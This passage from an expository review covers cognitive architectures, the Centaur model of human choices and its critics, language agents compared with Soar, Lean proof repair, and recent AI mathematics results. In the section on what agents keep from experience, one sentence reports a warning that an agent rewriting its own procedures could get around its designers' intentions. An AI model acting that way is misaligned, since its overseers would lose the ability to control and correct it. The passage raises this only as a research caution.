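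In the same article he set aside perception, neuroscience and gradual statistical learning as peripheral. He argued that people share such learning with rats, pigeons and insects, so it can have only a minor role in intelligence. That was a bad forecast, because language models learned to understand stories like the one about the raise through gradual statistical learning on an enormous scale.

Rosenbloom compares the two traditions directly. He separates an architecture from its variable content, such as Soar's rules or the trained weights of a language model, and calls the two together a system. "Generative" is his word for language models and similar networks. The advantage often changes sides between the architecture and the system:

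| Criterion | Architecture alone | Complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: does it match the facts? | Hard to judge for either | Testable for both, with shared benchmarks easier for generative systems |
| Lawfulness: does it consist of coherent, general principles? | Generative ahead | Cognitive ahead |
| Usability: is it clear, workable and complete? | Generative simpler, cognitive more complete | Cognitive clearer, generative more complete |
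| Beauty: does much follow clearly from little? | Neither | Neither |
| Comprehensiveness: does it cover the whole mind? | Cognitive ahead | Generative ahead |

Although Soar takes a book to describe and a language model's design takes only a few equations, a person can read Soar's rules, while no one can read the model's trillions of weights. Rosenbloom's ratings are his own judgments, not measurements, and some are out of date. He says that generative architectures lack deliberate reasoning except in limited forms, which is hard to defend now that such models work through olympiad problems. His judgment about learning is better supported, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, whereas Soar and ACT-R learn as they run.

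In 2023 Rosenbloom had also proposed a replacement for Newell and Simon's hypothesis. He reduced a symbol to a simple placeholder that can have numbers attached, and suggested that general intelligence needs a hybrid symbol system, which combines such symbols with quantities. ACT-R and Sigma easily fit this description. So do neural networks, if their units and connections count as placeholders and their activations and weights as quantities. This removes the conflict between intelligent networks and the claim that intelligence needs symbols, but only by using a much weaker definition of a symbol. In Newell and Simon's account, a symbol stands for something and can become part of larger expressions, and a single unit in a network need not do either. If nearly every computer program is a hybrid symbol system, the hypothesis cannot be refuted and gives researchers little guidance on what to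 build.

### One system for many tasks

Newell had hoped for a single program that could perform the tasks in many experiments. ACT-R has come closest to matching people in detail, but mostly with a new set of rules for each task. TacAir-Soar and Rosie are single systems with a broad range of abilities, but their builders aimed for competence and did not fit them to human response times. Spaun performs eight tasks with one unchanged network and matches some human data, but all eight tasks use digits and a few symbols. Dario Salvucci has argued for "supermodels", single ACT-R-style systems that account for behavior in several different areas. Rosenbloom treats these as exceptions and concludes that neither cognitive nor generative theories have been good at "single systems that simultaneously achieve high fidelity across a broad range of domains."

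He thinks it may be easier to start with a broad, approximate system and make it more accurate later than to do the reverse, and he has always seen Soar this way. McClelland and his colleagues, in their reply to Anderson and Lebiere, argued for starting narrow. Their 1981 model of reading explained roughly why people recognize a letter more easily inside a word. The psychologist Dominic Massaro then showed that the size of the effect did not vary in quite the way the model predicted. McClelland traced the mismatch to his having put randomness only into the final choice of a response, when it belonged in every step of the processing. He would have missed this if he had settled for an approximate fit.

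The narrow strategy depends on somebody eventually combining the pieces, and Newell complained in 1972 that nobody did. The broad strategy needs a system with enough knowledge to attempt every task, which no hand-built architecture has had. Rosenbloom's example of the broad strategy is Centaur, a general language model trained further on the results of 160 psychology experiments.

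## Centaur: one language model fitted to 160 experiments

A large group led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz of Helmholtz Munich, a German research center, built Centaur. They took Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with about 70 billion weights, and trained it further to predict what individual people did in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025) presented the result as a step toward the unified theory that Newell had asked for. A 2024 draft had gone further, calling Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, according to *Not Even Wrong*, a critical commentary by Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025). The published article leaves turning the model into a theory for future research.

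### One session, written out

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 60,092 people who made 10,681,650 choices in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues chose experiments that had public records of every trial and that they could put into words without losing much information, and they converted each one by hand. They wrote each participant's whole session as a single text, with the instructions first and then every trial in order. Most of the experiments study learning and decision making, though some test memory, such as recalling strings of digits.

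In one experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, B and C, to win points. The transcript begins with the instructions, and each choice then takes one line, such as `You press <<C>> and get -8 points.` The double angle brackets mark what the person did. To predict the next choice, Centaur reads the instructions, all the earlier lines, and then "You press" with the opening brackets. The researchers then look up the probability it gives to the letter the person pressed.

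Each prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, with the minus sign dropped. Lower is better. If the person pressed B and the model had given B a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.22. A probability of 0.2 would score 1.61. A model that always gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

Training left Llama's own weights alone. Beside nearly every weight matrix, the researchers added two thin ones, so that a layer that used to turn its input *X* into *XW* now produces

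*Y* = *XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂

Here *W* is the original matrix, *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the thin ones, and *α* sets how much they contribute. *L*₁ has only eight columns and *L*₂ only eight rows. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights, while the two thin matrices together contain 128,000. Across the whole model, the thin matrices added about 100 million weights, or 0.15 percent of the model's total. Training adjusted them only for errors on the human responses, not on the rest of the text. It went through the data only once because further passes made the model fit its training data too closely. That single pass took about five days on one graphics processor.

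### Better than the specialists

Binz and colleagues trained on 90 percent of the participants and tested on the rest. They compared Centaur with untuned Llama and with 14 specialized models from the psychological literature, which together covered most of the experiments. They also tried experiments that were not in the training data. The scores are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialized model |
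|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialized models and 56 percent for Llama. These advantages had effect sizes of 0.18 and 0.20 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small, but Centaur beat the specialized model in all but one experiment.

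The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialized models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such a model to each person, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of values to everybody. Centaur can still pick up individual habits from a person's earlier choices. For the three slot machines, the specialized model used values fitted to a task with two, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 expected from blind guessing. Orr and colleagues also complained that the comparison included no models built in cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar.

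Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did in six experiments from outside the training data, although in one of them the difference could have been due to chance. People take longer to respond when a choice is more uncertain. The uncertainty in Centaur's probabilities accounted for 87 percent of the variation in response times, compared with 77 percent for the specialized models. This is hardly separate evidence, because the researchers calculated the uncertainty from the same probabilities that Centaur was trained to get right.

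The improvement depended on the human data. Binz and colleagues tested three versions of Llama that other developers had tuned for tasks such as following instructions, and none predicted people better than plain Llama. A later study by an international group that included Helmholtz Munich researchers used a larger collection, Psych-201, which covers about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and the effect grows with each generation of models.

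### Running without a person to follow

All these scores come from predicting one choice at a time, with the person's real choices up to that point as input. Namazova and colleagues explained why this can mislead. Suppose one of two slot machines pays better for 50 trials, and then the other one does. A rule that repeats the last choice will predict most of a person's choices, because people mostly stay with one machine and switch once. But the same rule never switches when it generates all the choices itself.

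Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it, and called this a much stronger test. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines, knowing whether they have one choice left or six. With six left, it makes sense to try the less familiar machine. Centaur scored about as well as people, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree.

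Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and examined the pattern of choices. People explore more when they have more choices left, and then settle on the better machine. Centaur reproduced neither effect. Both this and the earlier finding can be right, because two players can win equally often with different patterns of choices. In the task where the better machine changes, Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Untuned Llama switched more convincingly, though it was worse at predicting single choices. For that task, the researchers used a standard learning formula as the benchmark rather than new human data, but people do reliably switch.

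They also gave Centaur a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. Participants have to discover a sorting rule from feedback, and the rule then changes without warning. Centaur kept using old rules and lost track of correct ones far more often than people, and a specialized model also beat it at prediction. These failures are serious for anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of human participants, as Binz and colleagues had suggested doing when planning experiments.

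### What happens without the instructions

If Centaur understands a task, its predictions should get much worse when the task description is removed. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where it had predicted people best.

| What Centaur received | Tasks in which it beat the specialized model |
|---|---|
| The full text | 4 of 4 |
| The record of trials, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
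| The record of trials, with an order always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the letters the person had chosen | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. The middle two rows are weak evidence for this. In one task, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens. The record describes each tree, the person's choice and the points it earned, so a careful reader could work out most of the task from the record alone. It also shows that the person does not always press J, so a model trained to predict people should give little weight to an instruction to do so. Centaur's predictions also became significantly worse in every altered version, so the missing text did matter.

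The last row is much harder to explain away. When Centaur is given only a string of letters, it must be using patterns such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that it could beat specialized models without being shown the task, and that it did worse than them in other tasks when the history of choices was removed.

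An analysis by Binz and colleagues points the same way. For two experiments, they estimated the best score any model could reach if each choice were independent of the others. Centaur beat that score when it could see earlier choices, but only matched the specialized models when it had to predict each choice separately. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from picking up people's habits, and less from a better account of how people do the tasks. Using the history is still legitimate, because a theory of behavior should include habits.

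### The two-step task and the brain scans

Binz and colleagues relied especially on an experiment called the two-step task. The participant chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. On the planet, the participant chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a spaceship flies to the planet it rarely visits, and the participant gets treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever led to treasure will choose the same spaceship again. Someone who plans will choose the other one, because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. People vary between these two strategies, and Centaur's simulated players varied in much the same way. The new story in the table above replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

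Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show that success at this task is not unique to Centaur. LAPITHS is their framework for judging whether an AI system is a plausible model of the mind. They gave five general language models the rules of the task and a file of trial data, then compared the models' answers with 300 human decisions. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, the other four scored between 0.55 and 0.58, and Centaur scored 0.51.

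The close result is misleading because the file given to the models showed which alien would hand over treasure on each trial, which no participant could know in advance. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from a coin toss. They also estimated the probabilities by querying each model 150 times at a setting meant to make it repeat its most likely answer, so the scores are not strictly comparable with Centaur's. The experiment therefore does not show that a language model can come close to Centaur with only a description of the task.

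The two-step task was also the main test of the claim that tuning made Llama's internal workings more like the brain's. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people, each making 300 choices. For each person and brain region, they found the weighted sum of Centaur's internal numbers that best predicted activity in two parts of the session, then tested it on a third part. The highest correlation was about 0.37, which corresponds to roughly 14 percent of the variation. Centaur's predictions were better than Llama's at every layer they compared, and much better than those of a standard learning model.

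In scans of five people reading sentences, the correlation was on average only 0.007 higher than Llama's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and the difference was not significant at any single layer.

Orr and colleagues argued that such correlations only show that both the brain and the model carry information about the task. One of the original results supports this argument. Centaur's predictions were best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press buttons. Binz and colleagues themselves suggested that this may simply follow from Centaur's success at predicting choices.

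Da Pelo and colleagues asked general language models to produce activity values for 14 brain regions during the task, and got average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with human scans. These figures are far higher than Centaur's, but they measure whether the regions rank in the right order, whereas Centaur had to predict how each region's activity changed from one moment to the next. The models had also seen a sample set of values and could have scored well by repeating it, as the researchers partly acknowledged. The results support their warning that high correlations can be easy to get, but do not show that untuned models match the brain as well as Centaur does.

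### Prediction and explanation

Helmholtz Munich announced through the news service idw that Centaur combined explanation with prediction. Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts human behavior but deny that it explains it. Olivia Guest, who studies cognition at Radboud University, told The New York Times (2025) that "Prediction in this context is a red herring", because no theory of cognition had gone into the model. In the same article, Russ Poldrack of Stanford called Centaur the first model that could do all these tasks the way a human subject does.

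Orr's co-authors include Christian Lebiere, who helped build ACT-R, and Andrea Stocco, who tested the Common Model on brain scans, so the group has a stake in the older approach. They argue that Centaur has no mechanisms that anyone can describe in terms of memory, attention or goals. If its predictions failed, researchers could not tell whether to blame the data, the tuning, the network's design or some of its 70 billion weights, so they would learn little about the mind.

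Orr and colleagues also object, much as Taatgen had objected to the Newell Test, that a theory should rule some things out. In ACT-R, a memory cannot become easier to recall simply because time passes without any use. They expect that Centaur could reproduce such behavior, or almost any other regular pattern. They are very likely right about the method, since the same tuning would probably work just as well on invented data from impossible people. The objection applies less to the finished model, whose weights are fixed and whose predictions can fail, as they did on the card-sorting test. Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur, like the people in an earlier study, guessed other people's moves in economic games much better than an artificial player's (64 percent right against 35), but this result describes one particular set of weights and doesn't limit what the method could have learned.

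In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argued that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thinking, and so behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that critics also objected to Centaur recalling too many digits and giving superhuman reaction times. Centaur learned how people usually do on digit tests, but the digits stay in its input, so nothing forces it to forget them. Its reaction times are just text that it predicts. The objection about digits is the most damaging to Centaur as a theory, because psychologists want to know why people can hold only a few in memory.

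Binz and colleagues gave one example of how Centaur could help with explanation. In the experiment, people choose between two products, each of which four experts have rated good or bad. The experts are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. Suppose the first and last experts like product A, and the last three like product B. DeepSeek-R1, a language model built for reasoning, read the records and suggested that people were picking the product with more good ratings and following the best expert only to break a tie. Here, this rule always picks B. On a measure that penalizes extra adjustable values and on which lower is better, the rule scored 181.7 as a formula, and Centaur scored 72.5.

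The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all ten, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a better expert. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies. One counts the good ratings, which gives A two points and B three. The other gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1.125 and B gets 0.875. The average favors A if the second strategy has more than 80 percent of the weight. The new formula, which a psychologist can read, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

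This is a sensible use of a model that predicts well but explains nothing, because it shows researchers which choices their theory fails to predict. Binz and colleagues' interpretation is less secure. They concluded that people combine two rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted ratings. But averaging two sets of weights gives another set of weights, so the winning formula is also a weighted sum. It differs from the one they rejected because its weights can vary from person to person.

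### How much of Newell's program it meets

Centaur comes closer than any earlier system to Newell's wish for one program that performs many experimental tasks. It uses the same weights for every task, so no modeler has to write new rules for each one. It also reads the instructions as text, as his third remedy required, though the tests without instructions leave some doubt about how much it uses them. Its range is narrower than 160 experiments suggests, because it covers only tasks that people can describe in words. No human participants have done the text versions for comparison.

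Binz and colleagues claimed in their supplementary material that Centaur was the first model to satisfy most of the criteria on Newell's longer list. Orr and colleagues disputed this by distinguishing the network, which training can change, from the trained model, which is fixed. They agreed that Centaur uses vast knowledge and language, but denied that it learns from its environment or behaves flexibly. Their denial of flexibility seems too strong, because Centaur can read the outcomes of earlier trials and adjust its next choice. Their objection about real time is stronger, because nothing in Centaur corresponds to the duration of a mental step.

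The main thing missing is a known control structure, the part that decides which operation comes next. Centaur may well infer something about a person's method from earlier choices, but any such inference is spread over its internal numbers. Binz and colleagues hoped that future work on those numbers would suggest hypotheses about people. Until then, a researcher who wants to know the method has to build a readable formula, like the one for the two products, which covers only one experiment. Doing this for all 160 would produce the collection of separate models that Newell complained about, unless somebody also showed that they fit together.

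## Language models joined to memory, programs and proof checkers

Engineers now build systems called agents around language models for long jobs. An agent has a control structure that anybody can read, because part of the agent is an ordinary program, whereas nobody can identify the control structure inside Centaur. The program gives the model a text, carries out any commands in the model's output, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until the job is done or the budget runs out.

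The agent's context is text that holds the instructions, the work so far and the results of earlier commands. A typical agent in 2026 also has note files that outlast the session and a computer for running the code it writes. It can often start copies of itself and exchange messages with them.

### One proof, rejected and repaired

The loop is clearest in mathematics, because a program can check the result. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A Lean proof derives a claim from definitions and known theorems, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows. For example, an agent proving a larger result might first need to show that if a natural number *n* is greater than 0, then *n* − 1 + 1 = *n*.

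1. The program puts the claim into the context, with an instruction to prove it.
2. The model writes a one-word proof, "ring". This is a Lean command that proves equations by rearranging them with the laws of algebra.
3. The program runs Lean, and the check fails. Lean returns the position of the error and the equation it could not settle. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 0 − 1 as 0, which makes 0 − 1 + 1 equal to 1. The claim is true only because *n* is greater than 0, and "ring" makes no use of that assumption.
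4. The program adds the error to the context. The model runs again on the claim, the failed attempt and the error, and writes "omega", a command for whole-number arithmetic that does use the assumption.
5. Lean accepts the proof and the program saves it. The model may also write a note for later, for example that "ring" is the wrong command for subtracting natural numbers.

Harder results need many such rounds, and engineers add refinements. The system in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) first tries Lean's automatic commands, so easy goals never reach a model. If they fail, it asks both a general-purpose model and a Lean specialist for a proof, because a single model tends to repeat its mistakes. It then sends the more promising attempt for repair.

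The largest known effort of this kind dealt with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time, settling a question open for about 90 years. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). According to company figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof in about 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing some 130 billion pieces of text, and another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

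### The match with a cognitive architecture

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, noticed that engineers were rebuilding, under new names, much of what Newell's generation had built. They proposed a common framework, CoALA, which describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and how it chooses among them.

Sumers and colleagues start from the oldest kind of production rule, which rewrites strings by replacing XYZ with XWZ wherever it occurs. A language model rewrites a text X as X followed by a continuation Y, and it assigns a probability to each possible Y, so they call it a probabilistic production system. In their notation, the Lean example runs from Q to QA, then QAE, then QAEA′, where Q is the claim, A the first attempt, E the error and A′ the repair. The model adds A and A′, and Lean adds E.

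The analogy extends to the rest of the agent:

| Part of the agent | Counterpart in Soar | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The context, and anything else the program carries from one run of the model to the next | Working memory | Free text instead of labeled items |
| Notes and records of past sessions | Semantic and episodic memory | The agent has to choose what to record, whereas Soar saves every episode automatically |
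| The model's weights and the program's code | Rules | People can read the code but not the weights |
| One turn of the loop | Decision cycle | A turn may include minutes of reasoning, whereas a Soar cycle takes about 50 milliseconds |
| Running code or Lean | Output to the world | Soar works out intermediate results in its own substates |

CoALA's decision cycle also follows Soar's. The agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. Many agents skip evaluation and selection and carry out the first action the model proposes.

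The match is useful for describing agents, but it breaks down at Soar's distinctive feature, the impasse. Soar reaches an impasse when its rules do not settle what to do next, and this marks a gap in its knowledge. A language model always produces some continuation, however little its training prepared it for the situation. It may write that it is unsure, but nothing in its design forces it to. In the proof example, Lean's rejection served the same purpose as an impasse. An agent that writes a legal brief or a business plan has no such checker, so it can make one error after another without interruption.

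*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, a 2026 critique of CoALA, finds another gap in how the framework handles memory. CoALA distinguishes facts from experiences but has no separate rules for keeping them up to date. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while a memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it becomes part of a pattern. ACT-R already has a formula for this kind of fading.

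### What an agent keeps from its experience

The agent in the example has no equivalent of Soar's learned rules. Sumers and colleagues call language models "stateless", meaning that nothing carries over from one run to the next unless the surrounding program saves it. The model's weights stay the same between runs, so it will suggest "ring" again.

Many agents store what they learn as notes. Sumers and colleagues describe one that failed at a household task, noted that the kitchen had no dishwasher, and used the note on its next attempt. Another saved working code as skills while playing Minecraft. *MAPLE* (2026) gives this job to a separate component, which searches the stored history for patterns without changing the model's weights. Agents do learn this way, and it is faster and cheaper than retraining. But a note helps only if the agent finds it at the right moment, includes it in the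 context and applies it correctly. Any of these steps can fail, whereas a learned rule in Soar fires whenever its conditions match.

Past experience in a model's context can also do harm. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, showed two language models their own failed proofs and asked for correct ones. One of them, DeepSeek-Prover, reproduced the failed proof exactly in 61 percent of its new attempts. Because language models are trained to continue text, seeing a mistake can lead them to repeat it as well as help them avoid it.

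Developers can also change the weights, but they normally do so in a separate round of training. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) tried to teach models to repair proofs this way. Public collections contain finished proofs and hardly any failed attempts, so the researchers had to make their own by breaking correct proofs. Sumers and colleagues expected that agents might one day decide when to retrain. They also warned that letting an agent rewrite its own procedures is much riskier than letting it take notes, because it could introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions. In 2023 they knew of no agent that could change how it learned or made decisions.

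### What the checker adds

Li and Li's main experiment measures how much Lean's error messages help an agent. They selected difficult problems for which they had a failed proof from each of two models. The problems came from MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics stated in Lean. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a much smaller one that specializes in Lean. Each model had four attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one.

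| What the model received with the problem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to produce a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and Lean's error message | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and an error message of the same type from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| The error message without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |

Showing Qwen the error message more than doubled the number of proofs it repaired, and the right message worked better than a wrong one. But a new attempt with no record of the failure did at least as well. Most of the gain from the message came from 50 problems where Qwen's failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean, which the message mostly served to reveal. Qwen solved 25 of these problems with the message and 8 without it. On the other 117 problems, it solved 15 with the message and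 10 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Longer runs gave similar results. With up to 64 attempts at each of 11 problems, Qwen succeeded in 44.5 percent of runs when it could see its recent failures and their errors, and in 62.8 percent when it started afresh each time. That difference might be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's is not: it succeeded in 24.5 percent of runs with repair and 75.3 percent with fresh starts. Repair did no better than starting afresh when Li and Li gave both methods the same total amount of text to work with.

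Starting afresh depends completely on the checker. If a model has a 5 percent chance of proving something on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 percent. Without a checker, the user would have 64 proofs, most of them wrong, and no quick way to tell which were correct. In these experiments, Lean helped mostly by showing which proofs were correct, and much less by explaining what was wrong with the others. Both models were small, though, and Qwen ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a stronger model might make better use of the explanations.

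*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar comparison for explicit search. The language model GPT-4 solved 4 percent of a set of number puzzles when it reasoned straight through, and 74 percent when a program had it propose several next steps, score them and go back from dead ends. The program carries out Newell's search through a problem space, with a language model in place of the hand-written rules. Later models back out of dead ends in their own written reasoning, so the same program would probably help them much less.

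### From AlphaProof to the Hirsch conjecture

AlphaProof uses the proof checker Lean in training. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is based on AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Lean takes the place of the game. Each command is a move, whatever remains to be proved is the new position, and a complete proof is a win. Because Lean checks the proofs, no person has to judge them, so the network could practice on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, the system generates many variants and continues training on them before trying the original again. This is an exception to the rule that an agent's weights stay fixed while it works, although what it learns is tailored to one problem.

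In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. The Google model that reached gold a year later wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language rather than Lean, and human graders marked them.

By late 2026, models were settling questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. One concerned linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of something under many constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The constraints define a many-sided shape called a polytope, and the standard simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of edges in the shortest walk between two corners is always at most the number of sides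 minus the number of dimensions. A cube has 6 sides and 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart, exactly at the limit. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that exceeds this limit, but only by about 5 percent. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the distance never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it.

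On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by an internal model. It constructs families of polytopes in which the greatest distance between two corners grows faster than any fixed power of the number of sides, even if a single step may cross a whole face of low dimension. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. No computer could store even one of its corners, so nobody could have found it by trying shapes. Only an argument in symbols could lead to it, whatever went on inside the network that produced the argument.

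Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. The certificate covers the disproof and the main bounds, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, but that takes much less time than checking 57 pages.

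Lean's role in the search itself is less clear. OpenAI has not disclosed how the model worked on the Hirsch problem, how much computing it used or how much people guided it. For Navier–Stokes, the agents had their proof before anyone translated it into Lean. In October, OpenAI released a large collection of other results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with Lean versions of many but not all of them. The notes to the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Readers need a checker to know which proofs to trust, even though the model can evidently find proofs without one.

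### Competing claims of vindication

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that minds need operations over variables and that ordinary neural networks lack them. He counts a language model that runs code or calls a proof checker as neurosymbolic, or hybrid, and argued in 2025 that the gains from such tools had vindicated the hybrid approach. AlphaProof is the best case for this view because its training depended on a symbolic system. Its network learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs.

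The opposite reading follows Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but that search and learning, general methods that can use more computation, always overtake this approach. Keller and Eisenmann cite the essay to explain why networks trained on raw text beat systems designed by linguists. On this view, Lean is part of the environment, as the rules of chess were for AlphaZero. It determines what counts as success but contains no advice on how to find a proof. In a 2025 essay, Sutton and David Silver, who worked on AlphaProof, cited AlphaProof as an example of a system that gets beyond human data by learning from its own experience.

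The evidence does not fully support either Sutton or Marcus. Lean comes with a large library of definitions and theorems that people wrote by hand over many years, the kind of human knowledge that Sutton expected to matter less and less. Sutton has also been skeptical of language models because they first learn by imitating what people wrote. The best results have come to depend less on the checker during the search, which weakens Marcus's case. Google won silver using Lean and later won gold without it, and the Navier–Stokes agents needed Lean only at the end.

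Part of this dispute is about where to draw the boundary of a system. A mathematician can do more with pencil and paper than without, but deciding whether the paper is part of the mathematician's mind would not settle a theory of that mind. Similarly, Marcus can count the proof checker Lean as part of the system and call the system hybrid, while Sutton's followers can leave Lean out, but both will expect the language model and Lean together to prove the same theorems.

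Other parts could be tested. One experiment would give successive generations of a model the same problems and the same budget, with and without code and a checker. If the tools' advantage shrinks with each generation, they were making up for something that more learning supplies. If it holds steady or grows, the hybrid reading is better supported. Li and Li's equal-budget comparison is the right template, but it covered only two small models at one point in time. A more important experiment would train two copies of a large model, one with verdicts from symbolic checkers and one with only human text and human judgments. Developers now train most leading models partly on problems whose answers a program can check, so a model that works without Lean today may owe its skill to checkers used in its training. No one has published such a comparison at the scale of the leading models, and it would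 be very expensive. Evidence from inside the models matters too. Some networks apparently build their own variables in training, which would support Marcus's theory of the mind more than his advice to engineers.

Qureshi and colleagues offer a third reading, in which groups of agents that talk to one another in ordinary language reflect Minsky's picture of the mind as a society. The Navier–Stokes figures seem to fit this picture. They come to about 48,000 pieces of text for every message sent, so the agents presumably worked mostly in private and passed on results, much as Minsky thought agencies would. But copies of one model share the same blind spots, as do the sub-networks inside it, so Lean is a better example of what Minsky wanted than another 9,999 copies would be. Pairing a general model with a Lean specialist is also a better example, and it works because the two fail in different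 ways.

The size of the group may not matter much. The average result in OpenAI's October release took roughly the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, which is far less than the Navier–Stokes effort took. To test whether a society of agents improves results, researchers would have to hold the total amount of text constant and compare one agent working for a long time, many copies working together, and a mixed team of different models and programs. Minsky's theory predicts that the mixed team will do best and that the copies will do little better than the single agent.
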